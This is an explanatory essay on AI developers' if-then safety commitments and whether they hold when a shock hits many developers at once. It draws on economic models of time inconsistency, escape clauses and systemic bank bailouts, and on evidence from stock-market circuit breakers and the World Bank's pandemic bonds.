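# If-then safety commitments by AI developers, and whether they hold when a shock hits everyone at once

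## What an if-then safety commitment is, and what correlated stress means

An if-then safety commitment is a promise that an AI developer makes before a danger exists: if one of its models turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place and hold the model back until they are ready. These promises are the core of frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will handle severe risks from frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability). Companies began adopting these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Most doubts about the promises concern what a company will do when keeping them becomes expensive, especially if that happens to every company at the same time.

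### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gave it its current wording in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024. He credits the phrase itself to an earlier paper. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to, but the model would make that knowledge available to anyone able to use the model.

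Under Karnofsky's commitment, if a model can do the adviser's job, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so restrictions on release do little good if the weights are easy to steal. A developer that cannot provide both protections must not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

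The *trigger* is the condition that makes the promised action due. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and defines it more precisely than company policies did at the time. A model crosses his tripwire if its advice would give a person without deep expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months.

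Developers can't ask novices to build and release real weapons, so they rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or can help a person do. These range from slow and costly laboratory trials with harmless stand-in pathogens to simple question-and-answer tests, which were the most common kind in 2024. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes might be close, and somebody then has to make the *finding*, the decision about whether the model has reached it. Because tests can understate a model's ability, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the response is due once the ability looks near. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the computing effort behind a model), with a sixfold safety margin.

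Who makes the finding varies a good deal between developers. Under NVIDIA's framework, only an independent committee can give approval at the highest risk score, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks than before but notes that these sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

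The *response* is what the developer must do after the finding: tighten security, restrict the release or, if neither can be ready in time, halt. A developer that promises to "stop development" ought to specify which stages of training it means. Pretraining is the first stage and uses the most computation. In it, a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning, typically a later stage, improves the model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A company that promises only to stop pretraining can therefore still make its existing model considerably more capable.

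An *exit* is any way for the developer to avoid the response without openly breaking the promise. Vague wording can be one. Another is an escape clause, an exception the developer writes into the promise from the start. Karnofsky recommends an escape clause for early voluntary commitments, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival that does not comply comes close to building more capable models. He also reproduces stricter wording suggested by METR. Under that wording, the developer would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then tell its employees, its board and state authorities outright that its scaling, the building of ever more capable models, was no longer safe.

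Developers can also amend their commitments. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve published policies. All twelve provide for updates, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by November 2026, five of them that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Some power to amend is sensible when nobody knows what the next generation of models will do. But it means that the same company makes the promise, judges whether the condition holds, and sets the terms for next time.

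### Why developers chose this form

If-then commitments appeal mainly because people who disagree about AI risk can accept the same conditional promise without settling their disagreement first. Someone who expects a model that can advise on weapons next year expects strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks such a model is decades away, or impossible, expects to pay for some testing and little else.

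A public if-then commitment also gives a company a practical reason to hire early for the protections it has tied to a level of ability. Securing weights against capable thieves takes long preparation, and so does making a model resistant to jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that get it to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete on safeguards, and that their trial and error would show regulators which rules were workable.

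Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, narrowed down which dangers warrant an if-then commitment. If a quick, cheap measure removes a risk, a developer should just take it, and no commitment is needed. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and for safeguards that are costly or need long preparation. If-then commitments therefore tend to be promises that are easy to make but hard to keep. A sceptic who signed because the trigger seemed remote has agreed to very little about what to do once it is met.

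The idea's originators did not think voluntary promises would be enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that introduced the concept, called them insufficient to contain the risks. Karnofsky's 2024 paper also warned against expecting them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written after he had joined Anthropic, he said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. His listed aims were to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A promise can serve all of these aims even if the company breaks it when the trigger is met.

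### From three company policies to an industry practice

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. The three companies used different names for much the same thing. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, identifies two common components: levels of ability at which continuing without further protection could be too dangerous, and a commitment to add the protection or stop.

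In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations from several countries agreed to commitments with the same structure. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA document archive, commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to say how they will keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot. It also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The signatories' approaches may "evolve", provided they publish their reasons. Each signatory was to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

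By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. The responses in these frameworks differ widely. Meta says it will not release a model that reaches one level and will stop development at a higher one. OpenAI says it will also halt further development at its "Critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. Microsoft says it will carry out further review and mitigations at its top levels. Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI developers now use, and point out that outside checks on compliance remain limited and no standard external audit exists.

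California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets each developer define the thresholds.

### What makes a shock correlated

Companies that build similar systems have made similar promises in their frameworks, so their triggers are unlikely to fire years apart. In 2025 they fired close together. Several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Multiple companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

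That was a shared trigger, but correlated stress is something narrower. A shock counts as correlated stress only if it passes three tests:

1. It hits many promisers together.
2. It raises the cost of the response.
3. It weakens whoever would punish a breach.

The 2025 episode passes the first test but, on the evidence of at least one company, fails the second. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it had put its new safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. What developers did in 2025 is decent evidence that they will keep a promise when doing so is manageable, but much weaker evidence that they will keep one when doing so is hard.

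In the second test, the harm to a developer is mostly ground lost to competitors. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any one company's pause as an opportunity. A shock increases this harm if it suddenly makes the models more valuable or brings rivals closer. In the third test, nobody can sue over most voluntary promises, so the punishment has to come from boards, employees, customers, the press, governments and other developers. These groups can lose interest. Anthropic's announcement describes a policy climate that had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. That shift took years, so it was a drift rather than a shock, but a sudden scare about a foreign competitor could plausibly push a government the same way in weeks.

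Two invented cases show what counts as correlated stress. In the first, thieves copy the weights of one developer's newest model, which has the weapons-adviser ability. The developer's promise about storage now applies, and keeping it may mean withdrawing the model, rebuilding its security and losing months of sales. Rival developers are unharmed, so customers can switch to them, and regulators have only one company to watch and several others to compare it with. The theft severely tests one developer's promise, but it is not correlated stress, however large the losses, because it affects only that developer.

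In the other case, someone publishes a cheap new method of reinforcement learning, and within a month five developers find that their models can do the adviser's job. A sixth company, which has promised nothing, releases a comparable model. If the five pause now, they lose customers to the sixth, so pausing costs them more than it would have when they signed. The government that might have held them to their word has started to treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and wants the models in service. This shock passes all three tests. Its first step is plausible, since Pistillo had already noted in January 2025 that some capabilities were getting cheaper to produce, citing a reported training cost of about $5.6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

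### Kept, suspended, rewritten, broken

To judge what a developer did under such pressure, we have to read the version of its commitment that was in force when the trigger condition was met. If the condition was never met, the commitment is untested. If it was met, there are four possible outcomes.

A promise is *kept* if the developer carries out the response in full and on time. Anthropic came close to a clear example in May 2025. It decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that a new model's weapons risk was low, and activated the stricter safeguards its policy required. Whether it kept the promise is easier to judge for the restrictions on use than for security, because by Karnofsky's account people disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights.

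A promise is *lawfully suspended* if the developer invokes an escape clause already in the text, in the circumstances the clause describes, and follows the steps it lays down. "Lawfully" here means according to the promise's own terms, regardless of what a statute might require. METR's wording requires the developer to tell its board and the authorities, so a developer that quietly continued training would not qualify, even if its rivals were as reckless as it believed.

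A promise is *rewritten* if the developer uses its power to amend before the trigger condition holds, so that the response will no longer fall due. A developer that amends its policy after the trigger condition holds, to escape a response it already owes, has broken the promise. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026 and said that it was doing so before its models reached the higher levels concerned. If that is right, the promise was rewritten. Not everyone accepts this distinction. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That is a serious objection to how much the original promise was worth, but it does not show that Anthropic failed to carry out a response it owed.

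A promise is *broken* if the developer did not carry out the response when it was due and no clause excused the failure. The clearest example so far involves a deadline rather than a dangerous ability. Of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, four (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) still had no framework listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline. The Seoul text lets approaches evolve but does not waive the deadline.

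Capability promises are rarely so easy to score. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers then used would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. If two careful readers of the same evidence could disagree about whether the trigger condition was met, an outsider may be unable to judge honestly whether the company kept its commitment.

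The labels also don't indicate whether the developer chose well. METR's 2023 post described a case in which cautious developers slow down, incautious ones rush forward, and the risk goes up. A developer that carried on in that situation without a clause permitting it would have broken its promise, but might still have made the right decision.

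## Why a shared shock weakens a conditional promise

A promise can stop being the best thing for a developer to do by the time it falls due, even if it was the best plan when the developer made it and nothing unexpected has happened since. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which uses a flood plain as one of its examples.

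The government would prefer that nobody build on the flood plain. But if people build there anyway, its best course is to pay for dams and levees to protect their homes. Anyone thinking of building can predict this, so if the government only announces that it will never build levees, people build houses there and the government then builds the levees. A law against building would have prevented both.

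The government in Kydland and Prescott's model departs from its original plan even though it weighs the whole future every time it chooses. Its policy in the second period affects what people do in the first, because people act on what they expect. A planner at the start counts that effect. By the second period people have already acted, so the government no longer counts it, and a different policy looks best. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no one's interests conflict. The loss may also be large. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, took a standard model of an economy, added a central bank that cannot commit to future policy, and found that welfare was much lower than under inflation targeting.

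An AI developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position. Early on, the promise helps it hire safety-minded people, makes governments feel less urgency about regulation, and may lead rivals to match it. By the time a model meets the trigger, the developer already has most of these benefits, so it only has to weigh what it would lose by keeping the promise against the penalty for breaking it. Kydland and Prescott's government wants what is best for the public, but a developer also has its own revenue to think about, so its temptation is probably stronger.

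Handing enforcement to somebody else doesn't automatically solve this. In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) report other economists' objection that if the government has to punish the central bank for missing its target, the time inconsistency just moves from the bank to the government. A regulator that threatens to pull a model from the market has the same problem. Once hospitals and public offices rely on the model, the regulator would rather not carry out the threat, and the developer knows it.

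### When a costly override beats a rigid rule

The obvious remedy is a rule with no exceptions, but such a rule does harm whenever events call for something else. Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in central banking. A central bank can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. If people see this coming, the country gets the inflation without the extra output. A law that fixes inflation at zero prevents that, but it also prevents the bank from helping in a severe slump.

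In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, leaves the banker alone in normal times, and keeps the power to override at a cost to itself. The threat of an override is enough to make the bank act when a shock is large. The bank therefore responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones, as Debelle and Fischer note in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* In Lohmann's model, this arrangement does better than either an independent banker who shares the public's preferences or a stricter one whom nobody can overrule.

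A small calculation, using the measure of social loss from Mihov and Sibert's model with an override added, shows why the cost matters. The loss is half the square of inflation, minus the size of the shock times the surprise (inflation above what people expected). Suppose the shock is 0.8 in normal times (95 percent of the time) and 4.8 in a crisis.

- Under a strict zero-inflation rule, the loss is 0.
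- A government with a free hand sets inflation equal to the shock every time. People come to expect average inflation of 1, and the average loss is 0.12, which is worse than the rule.
- If the government can break the rule only by paying a cost of 1, it compares that cost with what it would gain. The gain is 0.32 in normal times and 11.52 in a crisis, so it breaks the rule only in a crisis. The average loss is about −0.29, the best of the three.

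With any cost between 0.32 and 11.52, the government would override the rule in crises but not in normal times. A lower cost would leave it free to act as it likes, and a higher one would make the rule effectively rigid. These numbers also depend on crises being severe enough to justify an override. Athey, Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe found in a related model that a central bank should have less discretion the worse its time inconsistency problem is, and none if the problem is severe enough.

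But rigidity has drawbacks. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) argues that central banks were too slow to activate an escape clause in the 2008 financial crisis and that this helped make the recession deeper and longer. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner have made a similar case for escape clauses in trade agreements.

Mihov and Sibert argue that Lohmann's scheme is hard to set up because no government can choose the penalty for an override precisely, and people will rarely agree on which circumstances are extreme enough to justify one. British law, for instance, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", a phrase that an opportunistic government could stretch. An audit might help. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* describes a limit that someone may exceed only after an auditor has confirmed the need, and shows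 that this is the best arrangement if audits are cheap enough.

In the calculation above, the penalty for overriding was the same in both states. But nobody fixes the penalty for a developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise, and it may be lowest during a crisis.

An escape clause can also help bring on the crisis it was meant for. Obstfeld, in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that fix their currency's value against another but may devalue in bad times if they accept the political damage. Investors who suspect a devaluation demand higher interest rates, and workers who expect prices to rise demand higher wages. Both make the fixed rate more painful to keep. Suppose that in a mild recession, keeping the rate does the government 3 units of harm if nobody expects a devaluation and 7 if everybody does, while devaluing does 5. The government then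 keeps the rate if nobody expects a devaluation and devalues if everybody does, so either belief proves correct. Obstfeld concludes that such a clause may leave society better off, but may also lead to outcomes far worse than a permanently fixed rate.

Karnofsky's escape clause for developers whose rivals don't comply could have the same problem. If rivals expect a developer to use the clause, they have less reason to wait, and if they press ahead, they create the conditions for using it.

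### What correlation adds

So far there has been only one promiser. With several, the enforcer's best decision can depend on how many of them are in trouble.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models this with two banks and a regulator. Each bank lends to one of two industries. If one bank fails, the other buys it and runs it competently, so the regulator doesn't need to rescue it. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks badly, and a rescue may then be cheaper than a sale. The regulator would like to announce that it will never rescue a bank, but nobody would believe it. The banks therefore have a reason to lend to the same industry, so that if they fail, they fail together.

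The regulator could weaken that incentive, up to a point, by taking a large share of any bank it rescues. Owners left with too small a stake stop caring about profits and choose projects that benefit them privately, and the rescued bank then does worse than if the regulator had sold it.

There is decent evidence that authorities treat joint failures more gently than isolated ones. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of 33 systemic banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When single banks failed, authorities usually looked for a private solution and let shareholders take the losses. In systemic crises, government support came early and liquidations were very rare. Brown and Dinc, whom they also cite, studied large banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s and found that governments were slower to close or take over a failing bank if other banks in the country were weak too, even after controlling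 for the bank's own condition, the economy and the electoral cycle.

The evidence that banks seek out shared risk *in order to* be rescued is much thinner. Acharya and Yorulmazer say that no direct evidence links shared risk-taking to the hope of rescue. Before the debt crisis of 1982–84, regional American banks followed 24 large ones into lending to poorer countries. That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that managers copy each other to protect their reputations.

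In another study they cite, countries with unlimited deposit insurance were the most likely to have a banking crisis. Countries with no scheme came next, and most of those introduced blanket guarantees once a crisis began. Countries with an explicit but limited scheme had the fewest crises. This is only a comparison between countries, but it suggests that a modest, credible commitment may do more good than an absolute one that people don't believe.

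*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) traces banks' collective risk-taking to the cost of rescuing them. A central bank that cuts interest rates to save struggling banks affects the entire economy, so part of the cost is the same however many banks need help. The central bank will pay that fixed cost only if enough of them do. A bank that gambles alone can therefore expect no rescue, but if most banks gamble, the rescue will come anyway and a cautious bank will have given up profit for nothing. Farhi and Tirole write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." When banks in their model can choose how closely their risks match, they match them as closely as possible. Splitting large banks into smaller ones would not help, because the problem comes from the total amount of risk.

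Similar methods and competition for the same customers are enough to explain why AI developers built similar models and wrote similar triggers. There is no good reason to think they did so to force governments to excuse them all together. But an enforcer could be lenient even with developers that had arrived at the same threshold by accident. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model with unequal banks offers a suggestive parallel. The large bank wants to differ from the small one, because it can buy the small one cheaply if the small one fails. The small bank gains nothing by surviving alone and prefers to fail when the large one does. By the same logic, a minor developer that wants to drop a safety promise would do well to wait until the market leader drops one.

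### Five developers and a falling penalty

In a simple model, five developers have each made the same safety promise, and its trigger has been met. Each loses *D* if it carries out the promised response. If it breaks the promise, it incurs a penalty of 5 − *m*, where *m* is the number of other developers that also break it. Each keeps its promise if *D* is no more than the penalty.

The penalty falls as *m* rises because each additional breach leaves fewer compliant rivals for customers to switch to and makes it harder for a government to act against every violator. Investors may also be more forgiving. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe an argument by Rajan that markets judge a bank's bad results less harshly when a shock has hit its whole sector. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

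| Cost of the response (*D*) | If the other four keep (penalty 5) | If the other four break (penalty 1) | Outcomes that sustain themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keep | Keep | All keep |
| 4 | Keep | Break | All keep, or all break |
| 6 | Break | Break | All break |

When all developers face the same cost, a situation in which some keep the promise and others break it is not stable. The penalty for breaking the promise falls as more rivals break it. A developer still keeping the promise has one more rival in breach than each of the breakers does, so it would face a lower penalty than they do. If breaking the promise is worthwhile for them, it is also worthwhile for that developer.

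The middle row shows the difference between a shock to one developer and a shock to all five. If a shock raises the cost of keeping the promise to 4 for one developer while the others still face 0.5, the others will keep their promises whatever happens. The developer that was hit would lose the full 5 by breaking its promise, so it keeps its promise too. If the shock raises the cost to 4 for all five, all five may break their promises, even though no developer's own cost is higher than in the first case. At a cost of 6, a developer would break its promise in either case, but doing so would save it only 1 if it were hit alone (6 minus 5), compared with 5 in a shared shock (6 minus 1).

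At a cost of 4, the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. If a developer thinks that each rival has probability *q* of breaking its promise, it expects a penalty of 5 − 4*q* for breaking its own. At a cost of 2, it will keep its promise unless it puts that probability above 75 percent. At 4 the limit is 25 percent, and at 4.8 it is only 5 percent. As the cost rises, a smaller doubt about the others is enough to make a developer break its promise, so a rumour that would have been harmless a year earlier could lead it to do so.

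So far the penalty has fallen only because other developers break their promises. Suppose the government also loses interest in enforcement, which lowers every penalty by 2. Then even a developer that breaks its promise alone faces a penalty of only 3. At a cost of 4, all five developers break their promises, however much they trust each other.

Public monitoring can help in the middle row if it is quick. Suppose that three developers visibly begin the response in a way that would be hard to reverse. For each of the remaining two, at most one other developer can then be in breach, so each faces a penalty of at least 4 and keeps its promise too. News of breaches can have the opposite effect. One known breach leaves the penalty at 4, which is just enough to make the others keep their promises, but a second lowers it to 3, and the others then break theirs. A monitor that publishes only failures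 could therefore speed up a collapse. It would be better to report promptly both who has complied and who has not, since nobody can penalise a breach they don't know about.

Private talks among the developers would not be a good substitute. When keeping the promise means a loss of 4, each of the five developers loses 4 if they all keep it but only 1 if they all break it, so they would agree to break it. The model leaves out whatever each developer gains from the others' restraint, such as a lower risk of a disaster that would damage them all. If that gain is large enough, they would prefer to agree to keep the promise. Assurance contracts, which bind nobody until enough others have signed, depend on a gain of this sort.

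### Why each company's record can mislead

Suppose each of five developers breaks its promise on 10 percent of the occasions when the promise falls due. If the breaches are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 occasions. If one common shock causes every breach, all five fail together 10 percent of the time. In both cases, someone who inspected each company separately would find one breach in ten occasions.

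Even a rare shared shock can make it much more likely that all the developers break their commitments together. Suppose each of five developers breaks its commitment on 10 percent of occasions. A shared shock makes all five break on 1 percent of occasions, and their other breaches are independent. All five then fail together on about 1 occasion in 100, roughly a thousand times as often as if all their breaches were independent, even though the shared shock causes only a tenth of each developer's breaches.

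Correlation between breaches reduces some dangers. If one careless release is enough to give a terrorist group what it needs, the risk depends on the chance that *at least one* developer breaks its promise. That chance is 41 percent if breaches are independent and 10 percent if they share a single cause. Joint failure matters most where developers that kept their promises would have been useful. Such developers give customers an alternative, show regulators that the response is feasible and, in the model above, keep the penalty high.

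A clean record across the whole industry is weaker evidence that the promises are reliable if breaches share a cause. Suppose all five promises fall due on each of five occasions, and each promise has a 10 percent chance of being broken each time. If breaches are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 7 percent. If they all come from a common shock that breaks every promise at once, the chance is 59 percent, because most occasions have no shock. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs a joint record that includes some breaches and shows whether they fall on the same occasions.

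The occasions also need to be hard ones. In Mihov and Sibert's model, some central bankers would like to use inflation to raise output, but early in their terms they may vote like strict opponents of inflation to build a reputation. They find this worthwhile when shocks are small. When a large shock comes, the reputation is less likely to be worth the output they give up for it, so they are more likely to stop voting this way. Similarly, a developer that behaves well under mild pressure may behave quite differently under severe pressure.

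### When a disaster strengthens the promise

The argument so far assumes that a shock reduces the penalty for breaking a promise or makes the promise harder to keep. A disaster that everyone can see may have the opposite effect. If a released model helped someone kill a large number of people, customers and employees who had ignored earlier breaches might punish the next one severely. Governments might order every developer to stop, which would also make it easier for each developer to keep a promise to pause, because it would lose little ground to rivals that paused too.

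Suppose a disaster adds 3 to every penalty in the five-developer model, making it 8 − *m*. At a cost of 4, each developer now keeps its promise even if the other four break theirs, so the bad outcome can no longer occur. At a cost of 6, where all five previously broke their promises, all five could now keep them. The outcome depends on whether the disaster adds more to the penalty than to the cost.

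This objection is serious, and it may well be right about shocks that cause deaths people can trace to a model. Those deaths would probably raise the penalty for breaking a promise a good deal. A rival's sudden technical advance has no victims, and after one, a developer would lose more by pausing and governments would have a reason to overlook a broken promise. Some events would increase both the penalty and the pressure to continue. For example, an attack by a group using a foreign company's unrestricted model could convince some people that developers must stop and others that domestic developers must move faster.

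Bank regulators go easy on joint failures because closing many banks at once would itself do great damage. Whether the same holds for AI models depends on how much the economy relies on them. Withdrawing five models that people use mostly for convenience would be an annoyance, but if those models ran payroll and hospital scheduling, a government would find it about as hard to withdraw them as to close five banks.

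Researchers would need to know three things about each trigger to tell the two effects apart: how burdensome the response was, how many other developers broke their promises at the time, and what happened to those that did. If leniency is stronger, the penalty for each breach should shrink as the number of breaches grows. If alarm is stronger, penalties should rise after public harm, however many developers are at fault.

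Another test is to compare two technically similar incidents, only one of which reaches the newspapers. If developers keep their promises more often after the publicised one, alarm is probably the reason. It would also help to compare developers that would lose different amounts by keeping their promises in the same shock. If only those with the most to lose break their promises, that loss explains it. If those with less to lose then follow, the falling penalty for breaking a promise is the more likely explanation.

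Brown and Dinc's study is the closest banking research to this, because it compares banks in similar condition whose neighbours vary in health. But it measures how governments treat failing banks, not whether firms keep promises after a disaster. Nobody has a suitable record for AI developers yet. The 2025 safeguards, which Anthropic found manageable, belong near the top row of the table, where a developer keeps its promise whatever it expects the others to do.

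## Triggers that execute without a fresh decision: evidence from financial markets

In the five-developer model, each developer decides whether to keep its promise when the promise falls due, after working out what it would lose by keeping it. A developer could instead give up that decision in advance and let a machine or an outsider carry out the response as soon as the condition holds. Financial markets have used triggers like this for decades. Several fired during shocks that hit everyone at once, most of them in March 2020. The response usually happened, but often at the wrong time, and one trigger made the panic worse without ever firing.

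### Trading halts in New York and Shanghai

American stock exchanges all stop trading at the same time if the S&P 500 index falls too far in one day. They adopted these *circuit breakers* in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in a day. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 percent from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

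Nobody has to approve a halt. A computer receives the value of the index every second, compares it with the three levels, and sends a message to the exchanges if the index has crossed one. The index crossed the 7 percent level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, on one of those days a second after the market opened. Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities. Exchanges and large trading firms concluded in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. They were judging their own system, but the timings are a matter of record. In the slowest step, staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, stopped trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts changed hands.

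The halts were easy to accept because each exchange lost very little by stopping. The halts lasted 15 minutes and applied to every competing exchange, so customers couldn't move to a rival, as they would have if one exchange had stopped alone. The shock hit all the exchanges but didn't increase what any of them lost by halting, so it wasn't correlated stress in the full sense.

The exchanges took more than twenty years to arrive at the present levels. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12 and 19 percent at the time. By 1997 the exchanges had raised them to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had risen so much that these were far smaller percentage falls. On 27 October that year, the breaker fired for the first time, after a fall of only 4.54 percent, and then closed the market for the day at about 7 percent. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission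 (SEC), the American markets regulator, pointed out that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then raised the levels to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The exchanges later lowered the levels to today's.

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of more than 5 percent in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7 percent stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. On Monday 4 January, the index fell 5 percent. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that its loss reached 7 percent seven minutes after trading resumed, and that a head of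 sales trading told reporters investors had "rushed to the door". On Thursday, the market hit both limits within 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). That evening, after four trading days, the Chinese regulator suspended the breaker, saying that it had amplified volatility.

Economists call the rush to sell before a halt the *magnet effect*. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell at once, because a halt would leave them holding shares they cannot sell. Those sales push the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives other traders the same reason to sell. Obstfeld's currency pegs could fail in a similar way, because expecting a devaluation made the peg harder to keep. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a breaker and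 finds that prices become much more volatile near the threshold, so the market is more likely to hit it. The paper's data support this prediction. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

The Chinese evidence points the same way, though some of it is indirect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, those ceilings pulled prices toward them six times as strongly once the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the two days of halts delayed price discovery (how trading settles on a price) and contributed to volatility.

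Researchers disagree about whether the American halts had a magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group found none at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and turned back, and on the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed but never reached 13 percent. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. None of this tests the 7 percent level very well, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight falls in futures, and traders had little time to react to the threshold.

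The magnet effect is probably strongest where a severe halt lies just beyond a mild one. In China, only 2 percentage points separated a 15-minute pause from closure for the day, compared with 13 points in the United States. The American breaker of 1997 also had two levels close together, the second of which closed the market, and many people at the time thought this had added to the selling after the first halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests another possible remedy, tying the halt to volatility rather than to a price level, which in theory weakens the magnet effect.

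### Pandemic bonds that paid in full, and late

The World Bank's pandemic bonds involved far more money, and it took longer to determine whether their conditions had been met. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa had shown how hard it is to raise money once an epidemic has begun, so in 2017 the Bank raised money in advance by selling investors $320 million of bonds. If an epidemic met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries. In return, they received high interest, set at 6.5 percentage points above a standard market rate for the safer bonds and 11.1 points above for the riskier ones, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. Insurance contracts with similar terms brought the total cover to $425 million.

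According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- at least 250 cases in total, with laboratories confirming more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

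A modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, determined from World Health Organization data whether the conditions had been met. The donors and officials who ran the programme had no say in this, though they could decide how to divide the money between countries.

The Bank dated the start of the outbreak to 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March 2020. By 22 March, the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases and 12,784 deaths worldwide, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond?* The first growth test, in April, failed. AIR had to compare one week's data with the next, so although growth met the standard on 31 March, AIR did not report that all the conditions held until 17 April. Ten days later the Bank allocated $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by the end of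 September.

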